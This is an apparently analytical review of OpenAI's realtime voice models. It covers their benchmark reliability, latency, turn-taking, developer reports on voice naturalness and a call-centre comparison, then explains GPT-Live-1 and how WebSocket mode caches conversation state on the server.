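A company that gets the same kind of request every day needs an agent that handles it correctly every time. GPT-Realtime-2 was inconsistent in Ray and Barres's test, failing different tasks in each round. To measure consistency, Bogavelli and colleagues calculated three scores from their five runs of each scenario.

Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that succeed. Pass@5 is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the five attempts succeeds. Pass^5 estimates the chance that the agent would succeed five times in a row on the same scenario. It is the average of p⁵ over all scenarios, where p is the success rate in each scenario.

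| gpt-realtime-1.5 in EVA-Bench | Accuracy | Experience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average attempt (pass@1) | 46.7% | 56.6% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Five successes in a row (pass^5) | 28.3% | 21.5% |

The last two experience figures are averages of the scores for the three domains.

If every scenario were equally difficult, a model with an average accuracy of 46.7% would have a 2% chance of five successes in a row (0.467⁵) and a 96% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.533⁵). If the model always succeeded in some scenarios and always failed in the rest, all three accuracy scores would be 46.7%. The real scores lie between these two cases. The model handles some scenarios dependably, gets results that vary from call to call in others, and failed all five times in 29%.

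An inconsistent scenario is harder for a developer to handle than one that always fails. The first test will reveal a constant failure, and the developer can send those calls to a person. A scenario that succeeds four times in five will often pass a quick test and then fail for about one customer in five. Its chance of five successes in a row is only about 33% (0.8⁵).

### Interruptions and irrelevant sounds

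gpt-realtime-1.5 had the lowest interruption rate in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, at 13.5%. In τ-Voice it was the worst at ignoring irrelevant sounds, with a selectivity of 6%. An agent that rarely interrupts might be expected to know which sounds matter, so the two results seem to conflict.

An agent interrupts when it starts speaking before the other person has finished. The model interrupted at a similar rate in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 and on the realistic calls in τ-Voice, where its rate was 14%, compared with 1% on clean calls. Its lead in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 is less impressive than it looks, because the percentages are consistent with 13 interruptions in the 96 recordings it answered and the same number in the 92 that Gemini Live 2.5 answered.

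Selectivity measures how often the agent correctly ignores sounds that need no response. gpt-realtime-1.5 ignored 2% of murmurs such as "mm-hmm", 5% of coughs and similar noises, and 10% of remarks meant for someone else, such as "hold on". The average of the three is 6%. An agent fails if it is talking and stops within a second of such a sound, or if it is silent and replies to a cough or a remark within two seconds.

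An agent could get both results if it stopped talking whenever the caller made a sound and answered when the sound ended. It would seldom talk over anyone, but it would break off at every cough. It would also give way to real interruptions, as gpt-realtime-1.5 did 100% of the time. OpenAI's default turn detection, which Bogavelli and colleagues used in their test, uses silence to detect the end of a turn. That would encourage this behaviour, though neither group tested whether it is the cause.

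In τ-Voice, the Google and xAI models ignored more than half of the irrelevant sounds but also missed many genuine interruptions. Google's model yielded to only 56% of them and xAI's to 75%. xAI's model also interrupted callers far more often, at a rate of 84%. A developer who makes gpt-realtime-1.5 less sensitive to coughs should therefore check that callers can still interrupt it.

The model's low selectivity may partly explain why it completes fewer tasks on realistic calls. Interruptions and irrelevant sounds together lowered its retail results more than noise or accents did. Ray and colleagues didn't test interruptions separately from coughs and murmurs, so the size of each effect is unknown.

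### How long the caller waits

The published latencies for gpt-realtime-1.5 differ even more than its turn-taking scores, but they measure different waits. Ray and colleagues report 0.90 seconds, the lowest among their three models, and Lin and colleagues report 6.89 seconds.

The 0.90-second figure is the average of the 1.39 seconds the model took to reply after the caller finished and the 0.42 seconds it took to stop talking when the caller interrupted. The 6.89-second figure covers the time from the end of the request to the start of the sentence with the answer, including any tool calls in between.

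| Average time for gpt-realtime-1.5 | Seconds | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| To stop talking after an interruption | 0.42 | Ray and colleagues |
| To reply, without a tool call | 1.01 | Bogavelli and colleagues |
| To reply, all turns on realistic calls | 1.39 | Ray and colleagues |
| To reply, with a tool call | 2.40 | Bogavelli and colleagues |
| To make the first tool call | 3.89 | Lin and colleagues |
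| To say the first word | 6.36 | Lin and colleagues |
| To begin the actual answer | 6.89 | Lin and colleagues |

Tool calls account for some of the difference. Every request in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 needs at least one, while many turns in an ordinary conversation need none. The model also tended to stay silent while it worked, saying something like "Let me check that" before its answer in only 17% of cases.

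Tool calls can't explain all of it, because in Lin and colleagues' test the model took 3.89 seconds just to make its first tool call, longer than its whole wait on turns with tools in EVA-Bench. The room noise after each recording may have added delay by making it harder to detect that the speaker had finished. LiveKit, the software Lin and colleagues used to connect all six systems, may also have added delay. They didn't measure either effect, so 6.89 seconds is useful for comparing those systems (the cascade took 10.12 seconds) but not for predicting the wait on a real call.

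All three groups used simulated tools that return results almost immediately. A real booking system may take several seconds, and callers would wait that much longer.

### What the tests leave out

None of the three tests involves a real person in a live call. τ-Voice and EVA-Bench use full conversations with simulated callers, who are more patient than many customers. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 uses real voices, but only in recorded requests. All three tests are in English. This is typical of the field, according to *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 works published up to October 2026. Of 21 tests that look at the outcome of a task, only five use real human speech.

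Most tests are also weaker than these three because they don't check what the agent did. Only 13 of the 91 evaluation works in the survey do, by looking at the affected records or the actions the agent carried out. The others rely on evidence such as what the agent said or how well it timed its replies, so an agent that announces a change it never made could still do well.

Negi and colleagues also point to situations that hardly any test covers, such as an interruption while an action is under way. If a customer says "wait, don't cancel it" after the agent has started a cancellation, the agent may stop talking while the cancellation goes ahead. Testers would have to check whether the order still exists and whether the agent then describes the result correctly.

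A call may also involve several people. An agent on speakerphone might hear the account holder and a visitor, and only one of them may have the right to order a refund. The survey found 26 tests with more than two participants, but only two check what the agent does as a result. τ-Voice includes remarks to other people in the room, but it doesn't test whether an agent would obey an order from the wrong person.

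The survey's counts are approximate. An AI assistant drafted many of the classifications, and an author approved them. If a test checked records but its paper didn't mention this, the survey would count the test as not checking them.

### Older and newer models on the same tests

The best available comparison of reliability between gpt-realtime-1.5 and gpt-realtime, the model it replaced, comes from the τ-Voice test. gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 35% on realistic calls. Sierra's *τ-voice*, the company's own account of the test, gives gpt-realtime 30%. If both scores are for the same conditions, the five-point gain is encouraging, but it could be chance, because with 278 tasks each score has a margin of error of more than five points.

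Other companies' models soon scored much higher. Doolpa's news item *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) lists xAI's model, released in April, at 67.3%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 43.8%, and gpt-realtime-1.5 at 35.3%. The last figure equals the average of Ray and colleagues' three results for realistic calls, so it is probably the same measurement.

Artificial Analysis later ran τ-Voice itself, and the same xAI model scored 15 points lower. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports 52.1% for that model, 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2 and 37.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The drop suggests that the setup affects the result considerably, so scores from the two runs shouldn't be compared with each other.

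In that run, GPT-Realtime-2 was hardly better than gpt-realtime-1.5. *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a post on the little-known website BestHub, gives the older model 38.8%. If that is right, the newer one completed only about three more of the 278 tasks, despite its large gains in spoken reasoning and instruction following. GPT-Realtime-2 did lead on airline tasks, with 63%.

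The published results of EVA-Bench and Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 don't include GPT-Realtime-2. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested the later gpt-realtime-2.1 on a different set of tasks, including banking, insurance and guiding a pedestrian through a city. It completed 43.3% of the tasks at the first attempt, and the xAI model led with 49.0%. The paper didn't test gpt-realtime-1.5, so its scores can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since February.

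## How natural the voice sounds, and what developers can switch to

The tests of spoken tasks check what an agent did, what it said and when, but not how its voice sounded. Several developers who found gpt-realtime-1.5 more accurate than gpt-realtime still stayed with the older model because the new one sounded worse to them.

Naturalness is how closely synthetic speech resembles a person speaking the same language in the same situation. It includes intonation (the rise and fall of pitch over a sentence), accent, pace, emotion and nonverbal sounds such as laughter. Researchers usually measure it by asking listeners to rate recordings, commonly on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating is called a mean opinion score.

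*How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) suggests that the effect of a foreign accent on naturalness ratings may depend on how naturalness is defined and who the raters are. For example, a learner of Japanese might not notice an American accent that a customer in Osaka would hear at once.

OpenAI's three launch figures measured transcription, reasoning and instruction following, not how natural the voice sounds. A model could speak in a monotone without lowering its score on any of them.

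OpenAI promoted the model's voice when it released gpt-realtime in August 2025. The Decoder article *OpenAI's real time API picks up laughter, accents and switches languages* reported the company's claims that the model could notice laughter and speak in a "friendly" tone with a French accent. OpenAI made no such claim about the voice of gpt-realtime-1.5 in its launch thread.

### What developers heard

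Developers in the launch thread, *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, had a lot of praise for the new model. The developer with Dutch and Flemish customers reported much faster tool calls as well as better accuracy on codes, and the one with a French call centre also found tool calls smoother. The developer who posted the log of a 111-second call called the model by far the best their company had seen.

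The complaints were mostly about the voice. A developer working in Dutch and Flemish said the intonation had become worse, and many of their clients still preferred gpt-realtime even though it made more mistakes with codes. A developer working in Hebrew found the new voice flat and robotic and went back to the old one. A company working in Japanese also went back, because the new model often sounded robotic or like a Westerner speaking Japanese.

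When a developer's instructions told gpt-realtime to laugh, it laughed, but gpt-realtime-1.5 said the word "laugh" instead. When told to "laugh hysterically", gpt-realtime-1.5 said "laugh hysterically". The Hebrew developer had the same problem.

A company that trains hotel receptionists had used gpt-realtime to play guests with different accents and personalities. It reported on OpenAI's developer forum that with gpt-realtime-1.5, the accents had almost gone and there was barely any emotion. In a thread that opened with this post, another developer heard the voice change pitch and speed for no apparent reason, and a third compared it to an AI bored with its job.

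People with a problem have more reason to post than people without one, so the threads can't show how many developers were dissatisfied. But several of the critics praised the model's accuracy in the same post, so general hostility probably doesn't explain their complaints. They also described a similar loss in unrelated languages, and some had tried to correct it with new instructions before giving up.

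### A comparison in a French call centre

Only the French developer gave figures for the effect. Its agent speaks to customers who have waited too long in a telephone queue and may move them up. The developer randomly assigned each call to one of the two models, which had the same instructions and tools.

| | gpt-realtime | gpt-realtime-1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calls | 716 | 507 |
| Agent finished its task and passed the call on | 642 | 429 |
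| Caller hung up while talking to the agent | 74 | 78 |
| Share of callers who hung up | 10.3% | 15.4% |

Callers were about 50% more likely to hang up on the new model, a gap of about five percentage points. The developer reported a p-value of 0.008, which is consistent with the counts. If both models lost callers at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about eight times in a thousand. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points.

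These counts don't show why people hung up. The developer listened to some of the recordings and thought the intonation was less natural and customers seemed less confident talking to the model. gpt-realtime-1.5 also tends to describe what it is doing, and the developer with Dutch customers had to add instructions about when it should. A caller who has already waited too long may hang up on a talkative agent even if its accent is good.

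Keeping the instructions the same tested what happens when a company changes only the model, but it made the comparison less fair to gpt-realtime-1.5 because the company had been using those instructions with gpt-realtime. Adapting them to the new model might have narrowed the gap. The result also comes from one unusual use, in which callers were probably impatient before the agent spoke.

The sizes of the two groups raise another doubt. If each of the 1,223 calls had been equally likely to go to either model, each model should have received about 612, with a standard deviation of 17.5. The older model received 716, about six standard deviations more, which would almost never happen by chance.

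The developer may have chosen an uneven split, which would be harmless. If the split was meant to be even, something probably kept calls out of the gpt-realtime-1.5 group, and the result depends on how those calls ended. Suppose 209 calls were missing, enough to make the groups equal, and none of those callers hung up. The hang-up rate for gpt-realtime-1.5 would then be 78 out of 716, or 10.9%, and the difference would almost disappear. If most of the missing callers had hung up, the true gap would be wider than the reported one.

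### What listeners prefer

gpt-realtime-1.5 does better in blind tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people hold live conversations on subjects such as booking a dental appointment or ordering a takeaway, and choose between models without knowing which is which. gpt-realtime-1.5 has an Elo rating of 1000 and gpt-realtime has 944. On the usual Elo scale, that 56-point lead means people would prefer the newer model in about 58% of direct comparisons, or between 54% and 62% allowing for the margin of error.

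People may have preferred the newer model for reasons other than its voice, such as how it handled interruptions. Completing the task more often can't be the reason, because the newer model succeeded in 85.1% of the conversations and the older one in 89.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* defines success as making every required final tool call correctly and no unintended ones. The subjects of these conversations also don't call for much acting, so a model that has lost its regional accents and its laugh can still sound good when taking an order for noodles.

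In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, which also develops speech models, tested 15 voice systems. They played the systems recordings of callers, including hostile callers, urgent callers and callers on a bad line. People whose main language was English then rated the naturalness of the replies from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced them. This part of the test has 3,169 ratings of 568 replies.

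The test included gpt-realtime and GPT-Realtime-2 but not gpt-realtime-1.5, so it can't show whether the voice got worse in February 2026. The study used gpt-audio-1.5 only to judge other models' speech.

The most natural-sounding system was a cascade from the speech company Deepgram, built around OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with an average score of 4.27. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live followed with 4.19. Each system's score varied by more than that gap from one kind of call to another, so the order of the two means little. Still, a speech-to-speech model doesn't necessarily sound more natural than a cascade, even if it keeps the emotion in the caller's voice.

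GPT-Realtime-2 came second, 0.02 points behind the leader, at responding suitably when a caller's tone conflicted with the words, for example when someone said "yes" but sounded frightened. But it didn't reach the top five for naturalness.

The Japanese developer had asked whether OpenAI could check pronunciation automatically. Ayllon and colleagues also compared AI judges with human listeners, using speech synthesised from text. The AI judges agreed with people most when the question had a definite answer, such as whether a voice had read out the right number. For expressiveness, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It fell to 0.25 when the tests that made the intended emotion obvious were left out. A company could therefore use software to catch mispronounced numbers, but would need people to judge whether the delivery sounds flat.

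*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a separate blind test, compared 11 models during real users' conversations in more than 60 languages. Outside English, gpt-realtime-1.5 frequently replied in the wrong language because it had misunderstood a short or noisy request, a problem that better intonation would not fix.

### The older model's shutdown

OpenAI announced on 20 July 2026 that it will shut down gpt-realtime on 20 January 2027. In its list of retirements, it recommends gpt-realtime-2.1 as the replacement, rather than gpt-realtime-1.5.

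gpt-realtime-1.5 itself was not on the list in mid-November 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, and it gave gpt-realtime exactly six. If it treats gpt-realtime-1.5 the same way, the model will work until at least mid-May 2027. Some of its users still have a change to make before then, because gpt-4o-transcribe, which many of them use for the optional transcript, shuts down on 26 February.

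Some developers have asked OpenAI to keep gpt-realtime for reasons unrelated to its voice. In the forum thread *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a developer who makes a voice-controlled planning program reports testing how well each model turned spoken commands into tool calls. gpt-realtime succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, gpt-realtime-1.5 about 75%, and GPT-Realtime-2 at most 20%. The developer found that gpt-realtime-2.1 did even worse.

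These results differ greatly from those of the public tests, where the newer models generally match or beat the older ones. The company had built its whole system around gpt-realtime since November 2025, so its instructions and tool descriptions probably suited that model unusually well. The post doesn't say how many commands the tests contained. The results are good evidence that changing the model can break a working product, but weak evidence that gpt-realtime is generally better at calling tools.

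A company that makes cold calls had similar trouble moving from gpt-realtime-mini, a smaller model with the same shutdown date, to gpt-realtime-2.1-mini. In *New Realtime models on the API*, the developer says the new model announced steps of its script to the person on the line, with remarks such as "Bringing you into the identity step". It also took examples too literally, and could skip steps when told to continue if the customer agreed, "e.g. 'Yes'". Rewriting the instructions to describe the customer's intention, without examples, helped considerably, but the old model remained more predictable.

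### GPT-Realtime-2 and gpt-realtime-2.1

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 on 7 May 2026. Developers can set its reasoning to one of five levels, from "minimal" to "xhigh". *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) measured an average wait of 1.12 seconds at the lowest level and 1.42 seconds at the highest.

The context window grew from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, so a developer with a 20,000-token prompt has far more room for the conversation. According to OpenAI, the model can also make several tool calls at once and say a phrase such as "let me check that" while the user waits. The company said developers could control its tone better, making it calm when solving a problem or upbeat when confirming a booking. At launch, OpenAI gave scores for reasoning and instruction following but not for tone.

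Changing the instructions may matter as much as changing the model. The property website Zillow told OpenAI that call success on its hardest test rose from 69% to 95% with GPT-Realtime-2 "after prompt optimization". Zillow didn't say whether the 69% came from an older model or from GPT-Realtime-2 with its original instructions. Either way, developers who switch models without changing their instructions may not see the same improvement.

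gpt-realtime-2.1 followed on 6 July. OpenAI said it was better at recognising letters and digits, coping with silence and noise, and handling interruptions. The company also improved caching for its Realtime voice models in general, which it said cut 95th-percentile latency, the wait that only one reply in twenty exceeds, by at least 25%.

| Price per million tokens | gpt-realtime-1.5 | gpt-realtime-2.1 | gpt-realtime-2.1-mini |
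|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audio input | $32 | $32 | $10 |
| Audio output | $64 | $64 | $20 |
| Text input | $4 | $4 | $0.60 |
| Text output | $16 | $24 | $2.40 |

Only text output became more expensive in the full-size model. The logged 111-second call cost $0.26 with gpt-realtime-1.5, and it would cost less than half a cent more with the full-size model if the number of tokens stayed the same, though a model that reasons before answering may produce more. The smaller model would have cost about 6 cents for the same tokens, which partly addresses the complaint from the developer who said in February that there was no cheap version.

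### Two-way audio and full-duplex models

OpenAI's newest voice model, GPT-Live-1, works differently from the Realtime models. It came to ChatGPT in July 2026 and to the API on 10 September. OpenAI describes it as full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time, and contrasts it with "turn-based" models. Researchers have also tested gpt-realtime-1.5 in studies of "full-duplex" agents, including Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, but there the term refers to the connection rather than the model.

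The Realtime API is full-duplex in the sense that audio can travel in both directions at once, as on a telephone line. Its WebSocket can carry the caller's voice to the server while the model's voice comes back. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray and colleagues also describe their simulated calls as full-duplex. Each call advances in steps of 200 milliseconds, and either side may be speaking in any step.

A voice model can use a two-way connection without listening while it talks. In a turn-based system, audio arrives continuously, but the model starts its reply only when turn detection signals that the caller has finished. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) gives the example of Advanced Voice Mode, an earlier ChatGPT voice feature. That feature relied on silence to detect turns, so it could mistake a short pause for the end of a sentence and interrupt. gpt-realtime-1.5 works the same way with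 its default turn detection.

GPT-Live-1 keeps processing the caller's speech while it speaks. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while someone is explaining a problem, without treating the explanation as finished. This helps language learners who stop mid-sentence to look for a word. Speak, which makes language-learning software, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted its learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems.

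The two kinds of model differ in whether they keep processing the caller's speech while replying and use it to decide what to do next. Turn detection is not a reliable way to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that GPT-Live-1 supports it too, for developers whose programs need to know where each turn ends. The connection doesn't distinguish them either, because OpenAI's guide to WebSockets covers two-way audio for both.

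GPT-Live-1 conducts the conversation itself and passes harder questions and tool calls to a text model that the developer chooses. The caller can keep talking with GPT-Live-1 while the text model works. A restaurant might use a small model to take bookings, while an insurer might want a stronger one for disputed claims. Developers can replace the text model and keep the voice, which restores some of the flexibility of a cascade.

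OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-Live 1*, lists the price of a session with the model as $0.05 a minute, billed by the second, plus whatever the text model uses. The voice part of the logged 111-second call would cost about 9 cents, so the text model could use more than 16 cents before the call cost more than on gpt-realtime-1.5. That would pay for over 1.6 million input tokens on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap text model. GPT-Live-1 should therefore usually cost less with a cheap text model, but a strong model that reasons at length could use up the difference.

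Switching to GPT-Live-1 takes more work than switching to gpt-realtime-2.1, which runs on the same Realtime API as gpt-realtime-1.5. GPT-Live-1 has its own Live API, with different messages and a separate set-up for the text model, and it doesn't accept images.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than gpt-realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, interruptions and murmurs of agreement. The company also had people compare GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. They strongly preferred GPT-Live-1, including for how natural the interaction felt. This comparison addresses the February complaints much more directly than any figures OpenAI published then, but it didn't include gpt-realtime or gpt-realtime-1.5, and how natural an interaction feels depends on timing as well as the voice.

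### Whether the newer voices fixed the languages

GPT-Realtime-2 did not satisfy the developers who wrote about its French and Hebrew. In the thread *Gpt-realtime-2 voice is extremely slow (speaking slowly)*, one called its French accent really bad compared with that of gpt-realtime-1.5, and at times a bit like a German speaking English. The same developer thought it better at following instructions and calling tools, and was glad that it no longer switched occasionally from a female to a male voice in mid-conversation, as gpt-realtime-1.5 had. Another found it slower than gpt-realtime-1.5 in Spanish and Catalan, with less of a difference in English. (The developer who started the thread later found the cause of that particular problem: the instructions told the model to speak slowly.)

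A user in *New Realtime Voice Models in the API* called the English flawless but heard a heavy, annoying accent in Hebrew. These are again single opinions, but the complaints about gpt-realtime-1.5 show the same divide between English and other languages.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar limitation in GPT-Live when it launched in July. It said the model might have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages, but didn't name them. OpenAI's changelog lists nine voices added in October for particular languages: three for German, two each for French and Japanese, and one each for Hindi and Korean.

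| Language | Developers on gpt-realtime-1.5, compared with gpt-realtime | Users on GPT-Realtime-2 | New GPT-Live voices, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Flemish | Worse intonation | – | None |
| French | Less natural intonation, more callers hung up | Worse accent than gpt-realtime-1.5 | Two |
| Hebrew | Flat and robotic | Heavy accent | None |
| Japanese | Robotic or foreign-sounding | – | Two |

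*τ-Multilingual* tested GPT-Realtime-2 in five languages besides English, none of which is in the table: Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. Ray and colleagues found unnatural language in about 30% of the model's utterances, a lower rate than for the Google and xAI models in the same test. However, they use "naturalness" to mean word choice. For example, reviewers heard agents say in Portuguese that no flight had yet "been flown", and GPT-Realtime-2 often left out the small particles that end many spoken sentences in Mandarin.

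They scored the sound separately, using a Google model to compare the audio with the text the agent was supposed to say. GPT-Realtime-2 had a serious audible error, such as a mispronounced word or a wrong number, in 7 to 8% of utterances. A correctly pronounced sentence with flat intonation could pass both checks, so these results don't show whether the complaints are justified, even for the languages tested.

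Developers can also create a voice for GPT-Live-1 from a written description. That might suit the company that needs hotel guests with regional accents, provided the voice keeps its accent throughout a conversation. For a business moving off gpt-realtime in Dutch or Hebrew, the French call centre's experiment is a better guide than any published score. To repeat it, the business would need to adapt the instructions to each model, record how it intends to split the calls, and have native speakers listen to the calls in which people hung up.

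## How WebSocket mode keeps a conversation on the server

OpenAI built WebSocket mode so that its servers would no longer reprocess an agent's whole conversation for every request. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, described the older arrangement in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* a month before the launch. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. Codex's first request consists of its permissions, two sets of custom instructions, a description of the working folder, and the user's message. The model returns a tool call to read the file. The second request repeats everything in the first and adds the model's encrypted reasoning, the tool call, and the contents of the file, although only the contents of the file are new to OpenAI's servers.

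Each request is longer than the one before, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the number of requests. Suppose a job takes 30 requests, the first is 10,000 tokens long, and each step adds 1,000. The last request is then 39,000 tokens long, and all 30 together total 735,000. On average, the program has sent each token about 19 times.

This mattered less while models were slow. According to Yu and Nathan, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced about 65 tokens a second. At that speed, a 130-token tool call takes two seconds to write, long enough that the delay from the servers' other work is hard to notice. But OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model meant to produce over 1,000 tokens a second, which could write the same call in 0.13 seconds. Its users would have spent much of their time waiting for the rest of the API.

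### One job, message by message

OpenAI's guide to WebSocket mode has an example in which a model looks for a failing test in a developer's code. The job goes as follows:

1. The developer's program opens a WebSocket to the Responses API and identifies itself with its API key.
2. The program sends a message called response.create. It names the model and contains the task, any instructions, and the definition of a tool called get_test_results.
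3. The server runs the model and sends back a response with its own ID. The response contains a tool call for get_test_results, which has a separate ID.
4. The program runs the tool. The result is that a test called test_fizz_buzz expected "FizzBuzz" for the number 15 but got "Fizz".
5. The program sends a second response.create over the same connection. It puts the ID of the first response in a field called previous_response_id, and the new input contains the test result, labelled with the ID of the tool call.
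6. The server adds the result to the conversation it has kept, and the model continues. If it makes another tool call, the program repeats steps 4 and 5.

The program needs both IDs. The server uses the response ID to identify which conversation to continue and from what point. The model uses the tool call's ID to match the result to the right call, which matters when one response contains several calls. If the user has typed something in the meantime, the program can send that with the result. In OpenAI's example, the user adds "Now optimize it."

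In the short program in OpenAI's *Connect*, the server sends the text in small pieces while the model is writing, then marks the end with an event called response.completed. This piece-by-piece delivery is automatic over the WebSocket, whereas a program using HTTP has to ask for it. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, a program can't use the API's background setting, which lets a response run without the program waiting for it. Otherwise the fields of response.create are nearly the same as those of an HTTP request.

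In Bolin's README example, Codex would need to send one item in its second request instead of eight. The saving applies to the conversation but not to the settings, so OpenAI's example names the model and defines the tool again in the second message. The server also doesn't carry the separate instructions field over to the next response. Instructions that should last for the whole job belong in a message at the start of the conversation, which the server keeps.

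A program can also prepare the server before the model has anything to do. It sends `response.create` with `generate: false`, along with the tools, instructions or messages it already knows it will need. The server prepares them and returns a response ID without generating any model output. When a task arrives, the program continues from that ID, and the first reply can start sooner. For example, a code editor might do this when the user opens a project, before they send their first question.

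### What the server keeps in memory

The conversation state that the server holds in memory while the connection is open is called the connection-local cache. According to Yu and Nathan, it contains:

- the previous response
- the earlier inputs and outputs in the conversation
- the definitions of the tools
- material that the server has already prepared for the model, such as the conversation in the form of tokens.

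Before a model can read a conversation, the server arranges the instructions, tool definitions and messages in order and converts them to tokens, which takes longer as the conversation grows. With the earlier tokens in memory, the server only has to convert the new items and add them to the end. In the job with 30 requests, it would convert about 39,000 tokens in total instead of 735,000.

The server also has less checking to do, because some of the programs that check whether a request is valid now read only the new input. The server can reuse its earlier decision about which model to use and where to send the request. It can also do some of the bookkeeping that follows each response, such as billing, while the next request is under way.

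Yu and Nathan write that some of OpenAI's safety classifiers, which flag problematic conversations, also process only new input instead of the full history. They don't name these classifiers or report whether the change affects what the classifiers catch.

OpenAI's guide from June 2026 describes the cache as keeping only the latest response on a connection. By late November, a connection could carry several conversations in parallel, and the server kept the latest response in each. If the server returns an error when a program tries to continue a conversation, it clears the cached response that the program was continuing from, so that a later request doesn't build on outdated state.

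A long job can still outgrow the model's context window, which stays the same size when the conversation is kept on the server. The Responses API therefore offers compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version. A developer can have the server do this automatically once the conversation passes a set length, and the program then continues from the latest response ID as usual. If the program requests compaction separately, it receives a shortened list of items without a response ID and has to send that list as input to start a new chain of responses.

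### From a paused response to the launched design

OpenAI first tried to make individual requests faster, in a project that began around November 2025. Its engineers kept tokens and model settings in memory for conversations with several turns. They also connected the API directly to the service that runs the model, removing some intermediate steps, and changed the safety system so that certain classifiers could flag conversations faster. Yu and Nathan report that time to first token, the wait before the model's output begins, improved by close to 45%.

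That was still too slow for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, because the servers repeated work on the full history for every request. The engineers concluded that they needed a connection that stayed open and a server that kept the data already sent over it.

They considered two main ways of doing this, WebSockets and gRPC. gRPC lets one program call functions in another and can also stream messages in both directions. Programs that use it normally define their messages in a special format beforehand. A WebSocket carries messages without requiring such a format, so developers could keep the inputs and outputs they already used with the Responses API. Yu and Nathan add that WebSockets fitted OpenAI's existing systems with little disruption. Their reasons all concern convenience, and they don't compare the speed of the two.

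An engineer on the Codex team built the first prototype by having a Codex agent work on it overnight. The prototype treated an entire job as one long response. When the model made a tool call, the server paused the response and sent the call to the developer's program. The program ran the tool and returned the result in a `response.append` message, and the model continued where it had stopped.

OpenAI's built-in web search already worked similarly. When a model calls it, the server pauses the model, contacts a search service, and adds the results to the model's context. In the prototype, the developer's computer took the place of the search service.

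This removed nearly all the repeated work, because the server prepared the job once at the start and did its bookkeeping once at the end, regardless of the number of tool calls. In the launched version, every tool call still ends one response, and its result starts another. A job with 29 tool calls therefore has 30 responses, where the prototype would have had one.

OpenAI gave up the prototype's design because it was unfamiliar and more complicated to use. Developers would have had to rewrite programs that expected each request to produce a finished response. The launched design let them keep using response.create and previous_response_id, which matched what they already did over HTTP. OpenAI used the connection-local cache to get most of the prototype's benefit without the new pattern. Yu and Nathan say the goal was to come as close as possible to the prototype's low overhead, but they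 don't report how close the final version came.

A few coding startups tried an early version of WebSocket mode before its public launch. Users of the fast model GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark also had it early. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), Codex was already using a persistent WebSocket connection by default for that model on 12 February, eleven days before the launch.

### Adding instructions while the model works

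An open connection also lets a user send new instructions while the model is still responding. OpenAI added this feature for its GPT-6 models on 3 September 2026, and it works only over a WebSocket. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* gives the example of a model drafting a plan for a task-tracking app. During the drafting, the user asks it to keep the project small enough for one developer to finish in two weeks, and the program sends this request in a message called `response.steer`.

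The server confirms that it has received the message, but the model first finishes the item it is working on, such as a paragraph of text. The server also lets any of its own tools that are already running finish. It then starts a new response that includes the user's request. If the model needs a tool result from the developer's program, the server holds the request until the program returns the result.

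In the prototype, response.append continued the same response. Here the new instructions always lead to a new response, as in an ordinary conversation, but the program doesn't have to request it.

Steering can't undo what the agent has already done or cancel a tool that has started. A user who notices an agent deleting the wrong files can use steering to change what it does next, but the developer's program would have to stop the deletion.

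### How the cache differs from older features

Developers can avoid resending a conversation without WebSocket mode, because the previous_response_id field also works over HTTP. In an example from OpenAI's guide to conversation state, a program asks for a joke, then sends a second request containing only the first response's ID and the instruction to explain why the joke is funny, and the server supplies the joke. InfoQ is therefore wrong to say that a program using the Responses API over HTTP must resend everything at each turn.

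Codex chose to resend the full conversation with each request. Bolin explains that this is simpler for the company running the API, because its servers don't need to store anything between requests. It also suits customers whose agreements with OpenAI prevent it from retaining their data, since OpenAI couldn't store a conversation for previous_response_id to refer to. WebSocket mode avoids this problem by keeping the state only in memory.

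Switching to WebSocket mode should hardly change how much data a program sends if it already uses previous_response_id over HTTP. The program benefits because the server has the latest state ready in memory and doesn't have to rebuild the conversation. A program that has always resent the full history gets this benefit and also sends less data.

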